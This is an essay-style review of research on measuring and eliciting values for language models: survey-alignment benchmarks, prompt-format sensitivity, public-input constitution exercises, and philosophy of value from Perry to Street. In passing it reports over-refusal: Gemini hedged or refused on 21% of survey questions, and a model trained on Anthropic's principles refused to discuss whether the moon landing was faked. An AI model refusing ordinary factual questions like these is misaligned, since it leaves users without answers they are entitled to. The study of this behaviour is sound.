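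How well a model matches a country also depends on what researchers ask it to do. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, covering 13 combinations of country and language. When the models were asked the plain question in English, the average gap between their answers and the survey results was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each of the other kinds of prompt reduced that gap.

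| Model | Question in the local language | User is from the country | Answer as a person from the country | Predict how such a person would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4's answers moved noticeably closer to a country's survey answers when it was asked to predict them, but hardly moved when it was told that the user was from that country. The model could therefore predict some of what people there would say, but it didn't give those answers as its own. The improvements were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, while answers about trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult to match. Gemini's best score leaves out the 21% of questions on which it hedged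 or refused to answer.

Prediction closed at most 21% of the gap in Wedgwood and colleagues' test, whereas naming the country removed 61–71% of the distance in Daryani and colleagues' test. Differences in method probably explain much of this. Wedgwood and colleagues recorded one answer per question, which cannot match a divided public. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, answering yes still leaves a gap of 0.4. Daryani and colleagues asked for the whole distribution of answers and averaged the items, so an overestimate on one item could cancel an underestimate on another.

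Changing the language of the questions still does little to make a model's answers reflect differences between countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgments in several languages with survey data. The judgments varied with the language, but they were closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries and did not preserve the moral differences between countries.

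In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people on Schwartz's ten values, using 150,000 queries per model. Most models were farther from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Eleven of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the people of any country. These results fit the earlier finding that GPT was an outlier, and are a reason not to treat any of these models as a typical citizen of its closest country.

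### When the format changes the answer

These comparisons would mean little if a model's answers depended on how researchers laid out the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this with 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These trivial changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, so format could matter more than the national differences the test is meant to detect.

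Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues that found a similar problem with small changes in wording. Khan's team also had models rate job applicants' cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking the models to give reasons before their ratings changed their apparent preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

A model's answers also depend on the options it is given. Other researchers had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and reported that it valued those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues also found an unequal pattern with forced choices, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. People can be sensitive to the options too, as Bigman and Gray's participants favoured equal treatment once they could choose it.

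Khan and colleagues then told the models to answer as people from 15 countries. The answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the national averages as those averages were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. This is a demanding standard, because national averages differ much less than individuals do. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 around their country's average (an assumed figure), a typical citizen is nearly 1.9 times as far from that average as two countries' averages are from each other. A ratio of 1.94 could therefore be normal for an individual, but 6.14 is too high.

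Predictions of a whole distribution of answers seem to be more stable. Daryani and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which the distributions produced by original and altered prompts correlated above 0.96. This is plausible because a model can learn how Egyptians answered a survey, while there may be no comparable fact about how important the model itself considers God.

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who run such tests register their plans in advance, which would make it harder to report only the format that gives a striking result. They do not conclude that the tests are worthless.

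### Whether a model has the values it reports

Even stable answers would not show that a model has values. When a person rates helpfulness 6 out of 7, researchers can interpret the rating using decades of evidence about how such ratings relate to other answers and to behaviour, but they can't assume the same relationships hold in a model.

One such relationship is the structure that factor analysis finds in human answers. People who give universalism high priority tend to give power low priority, for example, and Schwartz's circle reflects this. To look for this pattern in language models, researchers would need answers from many different models. Atari and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses per question from GPT, roughly the size of a national survey, but this is more like questioning one person 1,000 times than questioning 1,000 people. The responses differ because GPT's output is random,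 so their differences can't show how values are related across a population.

According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models tend to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and to oppose power and achievement. This profile fits the circle, but training a model to be helpful and harmless would probably produce it even if the model had no underlying structure of values. And if all models have similar profiles, comparing them gives little variation from which to calculate correlations.

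A human scale may also fail measurement invariance when researchers use it to compare people with models. For example, people's answers to an item about obedience could reflect their upbringing, while a model's answers could reflect its training to follow instructions. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of translation by Chinese and American models, reports earlier warnings that using human scales on AI without establishing invariance risks an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing is being measured.

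Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have values, which they define as a stable structure of preferences reflected in judgments across contexts. They score the models on Schwartz's ten values, but such scores are meaningful only if answers to the items correlate in models as they do in people. Part of their evidence for stability is that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same wrong answer when predicting emojis, a task that has little to do with values. A gap in a model's knowledge could also cause a consistent mistake.

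Checking questionnaire answers against what models write is a more direct test. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gives models two versions of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, then calculates how likely the models are to produce replies expressing each value. It concludes that the questionnaires misrepresent how models behave.

The replies come from *Value Portrait* (2025), a set of everyday queries with five possible replies each. *Value Portrait* linked a reply to a value if 681 people's ratings of the reply correlated at 0.30 or more with their scores for that value. These links are less arbitrary than a researcher's own judgment, but because they come from people, they share some of the uncertainty about whether human measures work for models.

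### Finding values in conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, uses real conversations with a language model instead of a questionnaire. It looks for the values expressed in those conversations and arranges them in a hierarchy. This method can find values that nobody thought to put on a list. It also examines what a model does when someone wants help, which is closer to an operative value than a questionnaire answer is.

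Two models might get identical scores on a Schwartz questionnaire but still give different advice. For example, if a woman asks how to tell her father that she is moving abroad, one model might suggest ways to make the news easier for him, while the other might stress that the decision is hers. The first reply seems to give more weight to family ties and the second to independence.

Someone still has to decide which value each reply expresses, and another reader might see only tact in the first reply. The results also depend on what users ask. If most users want help with computer code, accuracy and clarity will seem to dominate, whatever the model would say about families. Similarly, a difference between two countries could reflect what their users ask rather than how the model treats them.

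### Training a model on value scales

Some researchers have used value scales to train models as well as test them. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) describes each reply by ten numbers, one for each of Schwartz's values. The number is 1 if the reply supports the value, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if there is no clear connection. The designer chooses a target in the same ten-dimensional space and trains the model to minimise the distance between its replies and that target.

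For example, suppose the target is 1 for security and benevolence and 0 for the other eight values. A user asks how much it costs to hire a killer, and the model refuses because hiring one is illegal. If this reply scores 1 for security and conformity and 0 for everything else, it differs from the target by one point each on benevolence and conformity, so its distance is √2, or about 1.41. If the reply also expressed concern for the victim and scored 1 for benevolence, the distance would fall to 1.

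Training requires a way to score new replies automatically. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 label 5,000 replies to provocative questions, using five different prompts and taking the majority label. Three people with psychology degrees checked the cases where GPT-4's labels were inconsistent. The researchers then trained an evaluator on the resulting labels. They judged the labels partly by their consistency. At the level of the ten values, GPT-4's consistency across prompts was about 0.72, similar to or higher than the consistency among people.

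Training succeeds when a model gets closer to the target, as measured by an evaluator that learned mostly from GPT-4. If GPT-4 mistakes politeness for benevolence, a model could get closer by becoming more polite. The three possible labels show whether a reply supports a value, but not which value should take priority when two conflict. The method also can't determine which target is right, because the designer has to supply it.

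*CultureLLM* (2024) rewrote 50 of the World Values Survey's 294 questions as questions and answers for fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model so that the supplied answers become more probable. If each country has one supplied answer per question, the model learns nothing about the people who disagreed. Testing the model on more survey questions could show that it had learned to answer like a country's majority, but not that it would treat people there well.

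A later study, *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025), judged this kind of training by how distinct the cultures remained, how well the models did other tasks and whether they kept their factual knowledge. It found that training on survey answers alone can make cultures look more alike and interfere with factual knowledge. One possible reason is that every country's training material contains the same questions, so much of what the model learns is the same. Adding encyclopedia articles, and especially descriptions of social situations, made the cultures more distinct, but there were still trade-offs between the three measures.

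### Whether a model should match a country

Durmus and colleagues say they set out to measure which opinions a model over- or under-represents, not to prescribe how it should reflect human values. Treating a low similarity score as a fault requires a further argument, because there may be good reasons for a model's answers to differ from those of a country's people.

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, checked how closely five models' answers matched those of WEIRD countries and whether the answers conflicted with human rights principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. A model could match a country more closely but conflict with these principles by endorsing unequal treatment that most people there accept. Someone who prefers the charters to public opinion in such a case needs a reason that the survey does not provide.

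GlobalOpinionQA includes a question on whether men make better business executives than women. Suppose most people in a country agree that they do, and a woman there asks a model whether she should apply to run a company. A model that had adopted the majority's answer might discourage her, while one that could predict that answer without adopting it might help her prepare for the prejudice she is likely to meet.

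## Asking people in many countries how AI systems should behave

A person's opinion on a subject does not show what they want an AI system to say about it. A father may believe that men make better executives and still want a model to help his daughter apply to run a company. Researchers and developers have therefore begun to ask people directly how AI systems should behave, by having them rate a model's replies, write rules for it, or judge which values should guide it.

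### Rating live conversations

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They paid each person £9 an hour through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and the other participants came from 33 smaller national studies.

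Participants first described themselves, their values and how they would instruct an AI model. They also rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy. The researchers then asked each of them to hold six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and continued with the model they had rated highest. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

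The design links what people say they want in general to what they prefer in a particular conversation. In the survey, nearly everyone wanted models to be factual, fluent and helpful, rating these qualities 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should fit their own values, which they rated 54 on average. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing a reply. The weak correlation could reflect a gap between conceived and operative values, but Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the models or the task might also explain it. Another possible reason is that nearly everyone rated accuracy close to 90, which leaves little variation to correlate with their later reasons.

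The models' rankings differed between groups. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than overall, and a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of these differences may be due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the results varied so much that the ten best models were hard to tell apart.

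Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small panel choosing one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the American sample as a whole tended to be less satisfied than when 100 people from the full sample chose. When 100 White Americans chose, people who were not White were worse off, but average satisfaction rose, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the White panel.

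No model was likely to receive the highest rating more than half the time. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45% chance of receiving it when it appeared among the four replies, well above the 25% expected if people chose at random. Kirk and colleagues published the data for other researchers and developers to use.

### Whether the replies reveal disagreement

People can only choose among the replies they see. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on her faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every model gives a secular reply, people's ratings will not reveal this disagreement, no matter how many people take part.

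Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how serious this problem is. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, in a local language, and chose the best of four replies to each. One reply was the default from Meta's Llama model. The researchers selected two others that expressed opposite values and a third that was balanced.

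Most of the requests concerned the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. On the survival axis, for example, a reply scored 1 if it favoured self-expression, 0.5 if it balanced the two and 0 if it favoured survival. Each person's score was the average for the replies they chose. In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, but many scored clearly towards each of the four corners. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of people's scores.

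That percentage is imprecise because each person made few choices. If the requests were evenly divided between the axes, each person made about seven choices per axis, or fewer if they sometimes picked the default reply, which the main analysis left out. Someone who picked at random among the other three replies seven times would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 about a quarter of the time, so some of the apparent variety among people is probably noise. A second round of questions would show how much. The models' lack of variety is clearer. When a model produced four replies to the same request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time.

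Zhang and colleagues raised these figures to 60% and 53% by asking a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". They then tested whether models could learn people's preferences from such replies. Using the opening messages from PRISM, they had GPT-4o pick the reply closest to a chosen value, such as tradition, and trained other models on its picks. Models trained on PRISM's original replies expressed that value hardly more than before, while those trained on the more varied replies beat their untrained versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The test shows that varied replies make a preference easier to learn, but not that people would like the resulting model, because GPT-4o both stood in for people and judged the results.

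Meta used the same remedy to build its Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid participants in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 opening messages, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can see how far they disagree. In PRISM, people mostly wrote their own messages, so a difference between two people's ratings could reflect what they had asked. Meta released the dataset publicly, so any developer can train a model on it.

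### Letting the public write the rules

When people choose among replies, the developer still has to work out what they want in other cases. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, instead asked Americans to write the rules. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population on age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such participants had caused problems in a pilot.

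Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed or merged duplicate, offensive, unclear and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

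To choose among these, they divided participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. For each statement, they then estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. The result, called group-aware consensus, is low if either group objects. In this invented example, group A is twice as large as group B.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants agree | Group-aware consensus |
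|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should never discuss religion | 95% | 40% | 77% | 0.38 |
| The AI should explain things clearly | 86% | 85% | 86% | 0.73 |

The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the statement about clarity would pass, although more than three quarters of participants agree with the other. A statement that both groups support equally needs about 85% support to pass. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The cut-off was much stricter than a simple majority, but it protected only groups large enough to appear in the voting patterns. A rule that matters greatly to 2% of the population would still need the support of most other people.

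The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's list contained 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's list of principles for its Claude models. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges replies by written principles and developers train it on those judgments. They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

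About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public placed more emphasis on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities. The two models scored equally well on knowledge and mathematics tests, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

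These differences fit the two lists, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the models followed their principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. Participants also did not say which principle should take priority when two conflict, which left the model to resolve such conflicts. The experiment shows that public input can change a model's behaviour, but a company still decides separately whether to use that input in its products.

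### Asking which value is wiser

Principles that win broad agreement may be vague. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, point out that the public's principles for Anthropic included choosing the response with "the most good qualities". Nearly everyone can agree with that, but it doesn't help a model decide what to tell someone who is considering an abortion.

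Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts from such cases. With support from OpenAI, they recruited 500 people representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three requests to a chatbot: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

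A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked the participant what the model should pay attention to when answering. If she replied with a slogan, it asked what the slogan was meant to protect, or about a time she had acted on that concern. It summarised her answers on a "values card", which she could edit. A card for the abortion request might say to look for people with more life experience who could help the girl get some perspective.

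Participants next read short stories, also by GPT-4, in which somebody moves from one card's value to another's, and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a change as wiser if the new value makes clear what mattered about the old one, or balances it with other concerns. If a majority said the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. One arrow shows that participants thought it wiser to help people put their own understanding into words than to list different viewpoints for them.

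The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked values. If some people judge listening wiser than giving orders, and others judge helping someone reach her own decision wiser than listening, the support for listening also counts towards helping her decide, which it would not do in a simple vote.

Klingefjord and colleagues hoped this would give more prominence to the values of people with relevant experience. They found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it concerns one value on one topic, and only about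 13 of the 60 conversations produced that value.

About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and the same proportion thought their value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. But GPT-4 wrote both the cards and the stories, and the researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story, a risk that Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could check this by showing other participants an equally persuasive story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. If a majority still saw a gain in wisdom, the arrow between the two values would reflect the storytelling.

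The method also had not been tried outside the United States. Many people may agree that one value is wiser than another because they share a culture, and people elsewhere might judge some pairs of values the other way. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph, so participants approved of a description of values without seeing how a model would apply it.

### What OpenAI changed

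OpenAI has used public input to revise its Model Spec, a published document that sets out how its models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people led to some changes, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported another exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third of the participants were in the United States, and all of the participants could read English.

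Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four replies to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most about honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

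That 80% is hard to interpret. Four replies form six pairs, so if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would reach 50%. It would also help to know how often participants agreed with each other. If they did so 80% of the time, the model did about as well as another participant would have. OpenAI also warns that the model had learned from earlier data on human preferences. It could therefore have agreed with participants by predicting what people like, even where the Model Spec left the question open.

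Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went through OpenAI's internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its rules on political content but did not adopt two more permissive proposals, declining to allow tailored political content and putting off a decision on erotica. OpenAI defines a clarification as making an existing principle easier to interpret without changing it, so participants influenced only the wording of the rules on politics.

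OpenAI had a reason for caution, because a participant who ranks four replies to one request can't see what would happen if millions of people made similar requests. Helping one person write a political message may be harmless, but a rule that allows it could make mass manipulation easier. Jaques raised a similar objection to the Moral Machine's questions about single crashes. But OpenAI's participants never had the chance to weigh this risk, so we can't tell from their rankings whether they would have accepted OpenAI's reason.

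### Compared with the older scales

In these exercises, as in the Moral Machine, people judge a machine's conduct, so developers have less to infer than they would from general value scales. Ranking replies also avoids the main response styles that affect those scales, though these styles can still affect PRISM's slider ratings.

However, these answers may go out of date sooner than answers to the World Values Survey, which can use the same question about the importance of family for decades. PRISM's participants judged models from 2023, which the researchers had told to answer in 50 words or fewer. A preference for one of those replies might not apply to a newer model that writes at length or acts on a user's behalf.

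The national samples are often much smaller too. The latest combined dataset from the World Values Survey and its European sister survey averages about 1,700 people per country, while OpenAI's survey averaged about 37 per country outside the United States. If half of 37 randomly chosen people prefer a reply, the true figure for their country could easily be anywhere from 34% to 66%. People who do paid online tasks in English are also unusual in many countries. The YouGov survey had larger and more representative samples, but it covered only five countries.

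Researchers rarely test whether the answers are comparable across countries, though measurement invariance matters as much for a chatbot's reply as for a questionnaire item. A religious reply to a bereaved person might sound like ordinary politeness in Hindi but like preaching in French. If more Indians than French people chose it, the two groups might simply have read it differently. Researchers could check this by asking people in both countries how religious each reply sounds before comparing their choices.

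The organisers also decide what people can express. Huang and colleagues removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a list of principles cannot give a model the means to do so. That was sensible for training, but it left out a view about what AI systems should do. OpenAI chose the requests and supplied the replies. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules in its Model Spec.

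OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. But participants in the 2025 survey could only advise, and OpenAI lists as a limitation that it did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The company could have shown them the new wording and some replies that followed it, and published how many approved.

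## Whether facts about what people value show what ought to be served

If 90% of people in a survey say that an AI system should keep a user's secrets, that is a fact about what they think. Whether the system ought to keep those secrets is a question about what Morris called object value, meaning what is preferable regardless of whether anyone prefers it. Some philosophers and social scientists have tried to connect the two by arguing that a science of what people value is already partly a science of what is good.

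### The case for a science of the good

In *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*, a chapter of his book *Realms of Value*, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry proposed that anything has value if somebody takes an interest in it. By interest he meant being for or against something, as when people like, want, hope for or fear it. A nurse's interest in her patient's recovery counts as much as her interest in her wages. On this definition, anyone who observes that people want peace has found that peace has value, and others can check the finding.

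Perry treated goodness as a relation, like being a brother. A man can be Ana's brother without being Ben's. Similarly, a drug can be good in relation to an addict's craving but bad in relation to his interest in staying healthy. The craving itself can also be bad, because it conflicts with his other interests.

Nearly everything interests somebody, so Perry also needed a way to say that some things are better than others. In *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation*, a later chapter, he lists several standards, including how intense or lasting an interest is, how many people share it and how free it is from factual error. He admits that any rule for weighing these standards against each other would be arbitrary. He therefore relies on inclusiveness, which ranks a set of interests above any part of it. For example, satisfying a woman's interests in health, friendship and work is better than satisfying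 only her interest in work. But this standard cannot rank health against work, because neither includes the other. With ten separate interests, it could rank only about 11% of the possible pairs of combinations of them.

John Dewey also connected value with what people like, but he thought that liking something only raises the question of its value. In *The Construction of Good*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty*, he separates the desired from the desirable and the satisfying from the satisfactory. Someone who calls a thing satisfying reports a fact, while someone who calls it satisfactory predicts that it will continue to serve.

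Dewey thought that people could test moral judgments against evidence by looking at the widest consequences for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* illustrates this kind of test with a woman who likes ice cream but gets a stomach ache from it. She can give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind. She works out which option she would be happiest with, tries it and learns whether she was right. Evidence can therefore confirm or refute her judgment that the lactose-free kind is better.

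On Dewey's view, a value survey collects hypotheses, which become evidence of what is good only when people act on them and see how they like the results. He also rejected any permanent ranking of values, so he would not have accepted a worldwide ranking such as Schwartz and Bardi's as a guide to conduct. According to McDonald's *Dewey’s Theory of Values*, Dewey measured how much people value an end by the care they take to achieve it, not by what they say about it. Perry similarly defined interest through what people do. Dewey and Perry therefore give more weight to operative values than to conceived ones.

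In *The Scientific Study of Values and Contemporary Civilization*, the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn (1958) looked for evidence in what cultures have in common. He distinguished matters of taste, such as choosing between a kimono and an Arab robe, from local values, which suit a particular time and place, and from universal values, which every culture holds in some form. His universal values include telling the truth, prohibiting incest, condemning unjustifiable killing and conforming to the culture's own rules. He warned that "a universal may not be facilely transmuted into an absolute". But because cultures differ so much in other respects, he thought the burden of proof fell on anyone who denied that the universals rest on something necessary or appropriate.

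Some of these universals give little guidance. Cultures can all condemn unjustifiable killing while disagreeing about which killings are justified. Conformity creates a worse problem, because if its presence in every culture gave it moral authority, each culture's rules would have authority too, including any rule that required people to lie.

Still, the three views together make a serious case. It is hard to see how a life could go well for someone if it satisfied none of her interests. Experience can correct many mistaken interests. A value that appears in every culture is also unlikely to be one culture's mistake.

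### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Applied to surveys, his complaint becomes this argument:

1. A conclusion about what ought to be done follows only if at least one premise concerns what ought to be done.
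2. Survey results concern only what people say, want or do.
3. Therefore, survey results alone cannot show what an AI system ought to serve.

Suppose a survey finds that 90% of a country's people rate honesty as very important. To conclude that an AI system used there ought to be honest, a designer needs a further premise, such as that the system ought to respect what most people there consider important. A second survey can't establish that premise, because even if 90% agreed with it, their agreement would be another fact about what people think. Morris needed such a premise when he concluded from the popularity of Way 7 that nations should heed the ideal of "integral man".

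Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that an AI system cannot become ethical just by learning from people's choices and beliefs, because these can be mistaken.

A naturalist, someone who thinks that facts about goodness are facts about the natural world, can accept the argument and supply the missing premise. Perry's premise would be that people ought to promote what satisfies interests, and Dewey's that they ought to do what they would value after seeing the consequences. Medicine relies on a similar premise and is still scientific. A doctor who tells a patient to take a pill assumes that the patient ought to get well. Nearly everyone accepts that premise, but people disagree about which interests an AI system ought to serve, and more survey data cannot settle that disagreement.

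The philosopher G. E. Moore attacked definitions such as Perry's in *Principia Ethica* (1903). His open-question argument runs as follows:

1. If "good" meant "an object of interest", nobody who understood the words could wonder whether an object of interest was good, just as nobody can wonder whether a bachelor is unmarried.
2. People can wonder about this, for example when they ask whether a drug that an addict craves is good.
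3. Therefore, "good" does not mean "an object of interest".

Perry answers that he is proposing a meaning for "value", not reporting the existing one, because people mean too many things by the word. He defends his proposal by how well it helps to describe morality, law, art and other parts of life. He adds that people once thought heat and matter could not be defined either. Later naturalists compare goodness with water. People who understood the word "water" could wonder whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Moore's question could likewise stay open even if goodness and some natural property were the same thing.

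These replies show that Moore did not prove that goodness lies outside nature. But if Perry can choose what "value" means, his choice gives nobody a reason to serve the things that fit his definition. A designer could agree that the drug has value for the addict and still ask whether an AI system should help him buy it. For the comparison with water to hold, Perry would need evidence that goodness and being an object of interest are the same thing, as chemists had evidence that water is H2O.

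### Values that are common but wrong

Most people in some past societies accepted slavery, but it was still wrong there, so wide acceptance does not make a practice right.

Perry could reply that the enslaved also had interests, and that their interest in freedom counted whether or not anyone asked them. Defenders of slavery also relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved. The argument therefore refutes the view that the majority is always right, which Perry did not hold.

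His reply is weaker when the victims are few. Gabriel points out that some people have preferences about other people's sexuality or private behaviour. Suppose 97 people want to stop three others from living as they choose. Nothing can satisfy both groups, so inclusiveness cannot decide between them. Intensity does not help the three either, because Perry uses it only to compare objects of the same interest. Counting people favours the 97. Their preference may not rest on false beliefs, since Perry denies that ignorance explains all bad values and remarks that the wolf is no less intelligent than the sheep. To protect the three reliably, a designer would need some basis other than counting preferences for limiting which preferences count.

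### Preferences adapted to deprivation

People's preferences can be a poor guide to what they are owed, even when those preferences concern only their own lives. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Gabriel quotes, observed that people who have known mostly misfortune may accept deprivation more easily than people who grew up in better circumstances. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural India who apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme taught them to see it differently. If people are owed no less when hardship has lowered their expectations, those expectations do not show that they are owed little.

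According to Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis, by contrast, people give priority to what they lack. Both this effect and adaptation may be real, which makes ratings hard to correct. People may rate education low because they have plenty of it or because they have given up hope of getting it. A designer who raised every poor country's rating to allow for adaptation would be wrong wherever scarcity had already raised it.

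A naturalist can answer with Dewey's test, which is to let people try the alternative. Suppose 40% of women who cannot read say they would like to learn, while 98% of those who do learn would refuse to give up reading. This suggests that many of the other 60% are indifferent because they have never experienced reading. The women who learned may have adapted to reading, just as the others have adapted to doing without it, but the learners' answers still deserve more weight because they have lived both ways. The test works less well for choices that people cannot reverse, such as whether to have children.

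Sen and Nussbaum prefer to judge lives by what people can do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics, rather than by how satisfied they feel. This avoids relying on preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances, but someone has to decide which abilities matter.

### Agreement as evidence

Agreement between cultures could be evidence that their shared values are correct, provided they reached those values independently. Suppose each of ten cultures has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a practice is wrong, and neither answer is more likely in advance. If all ten independently judge it wrong, the odds that they are right are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If they all took their judgment from one source, their agreement counts as only one judgment, and the odds are 1.5 to 1.

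Schwartz and Bardi found that most nations rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. The philosopher Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) suggests that these nations' rankings may not be independent evidence of what is good. Ancestors who cared for their children and returned favours tended to leave more descendants, so natural selection favoured people inclined to judge these things good, whether or not those judgments were true.

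Street directs the argument at moral realists, who believe in moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If they say that natural selection was unrelated to those truths, human judgments would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. If they say that selection favoured people who recognised moral truths, they need to explain why recognising them helped. Street thinks a better scientific explanation is that selection favoured certain judgments because they led to useful behaviour.

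A realist can reply that evolution also produced eyesight, which people rightly trust. But seeing a predator usually helps only if the predator is there, while a parent who thinks she ought to feed her children will raise more of them whatever the moral truth is. Realists have a stronger case with values that evolution explains less easily. In Schwartz and Bardi's general samples, universalism tied for second with self-direction, although concern for distant strangers probably did little to help anyone's ancestors reproduce. People may have arrived at it by reasoning. However, they ranked benevolence towards those close to them first, as Street's explanation would predict, and they may also have given answers they knew would sound good.

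Street's argument is not a problem for Perry, because she concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things, which is close to his own view. If people everywhere want their friends to do well, Perry can count their friends' doing well as good, whatever made people want it. For him, though, agreement shows only that many people share an interest, not that there is a moral truth beyond that.

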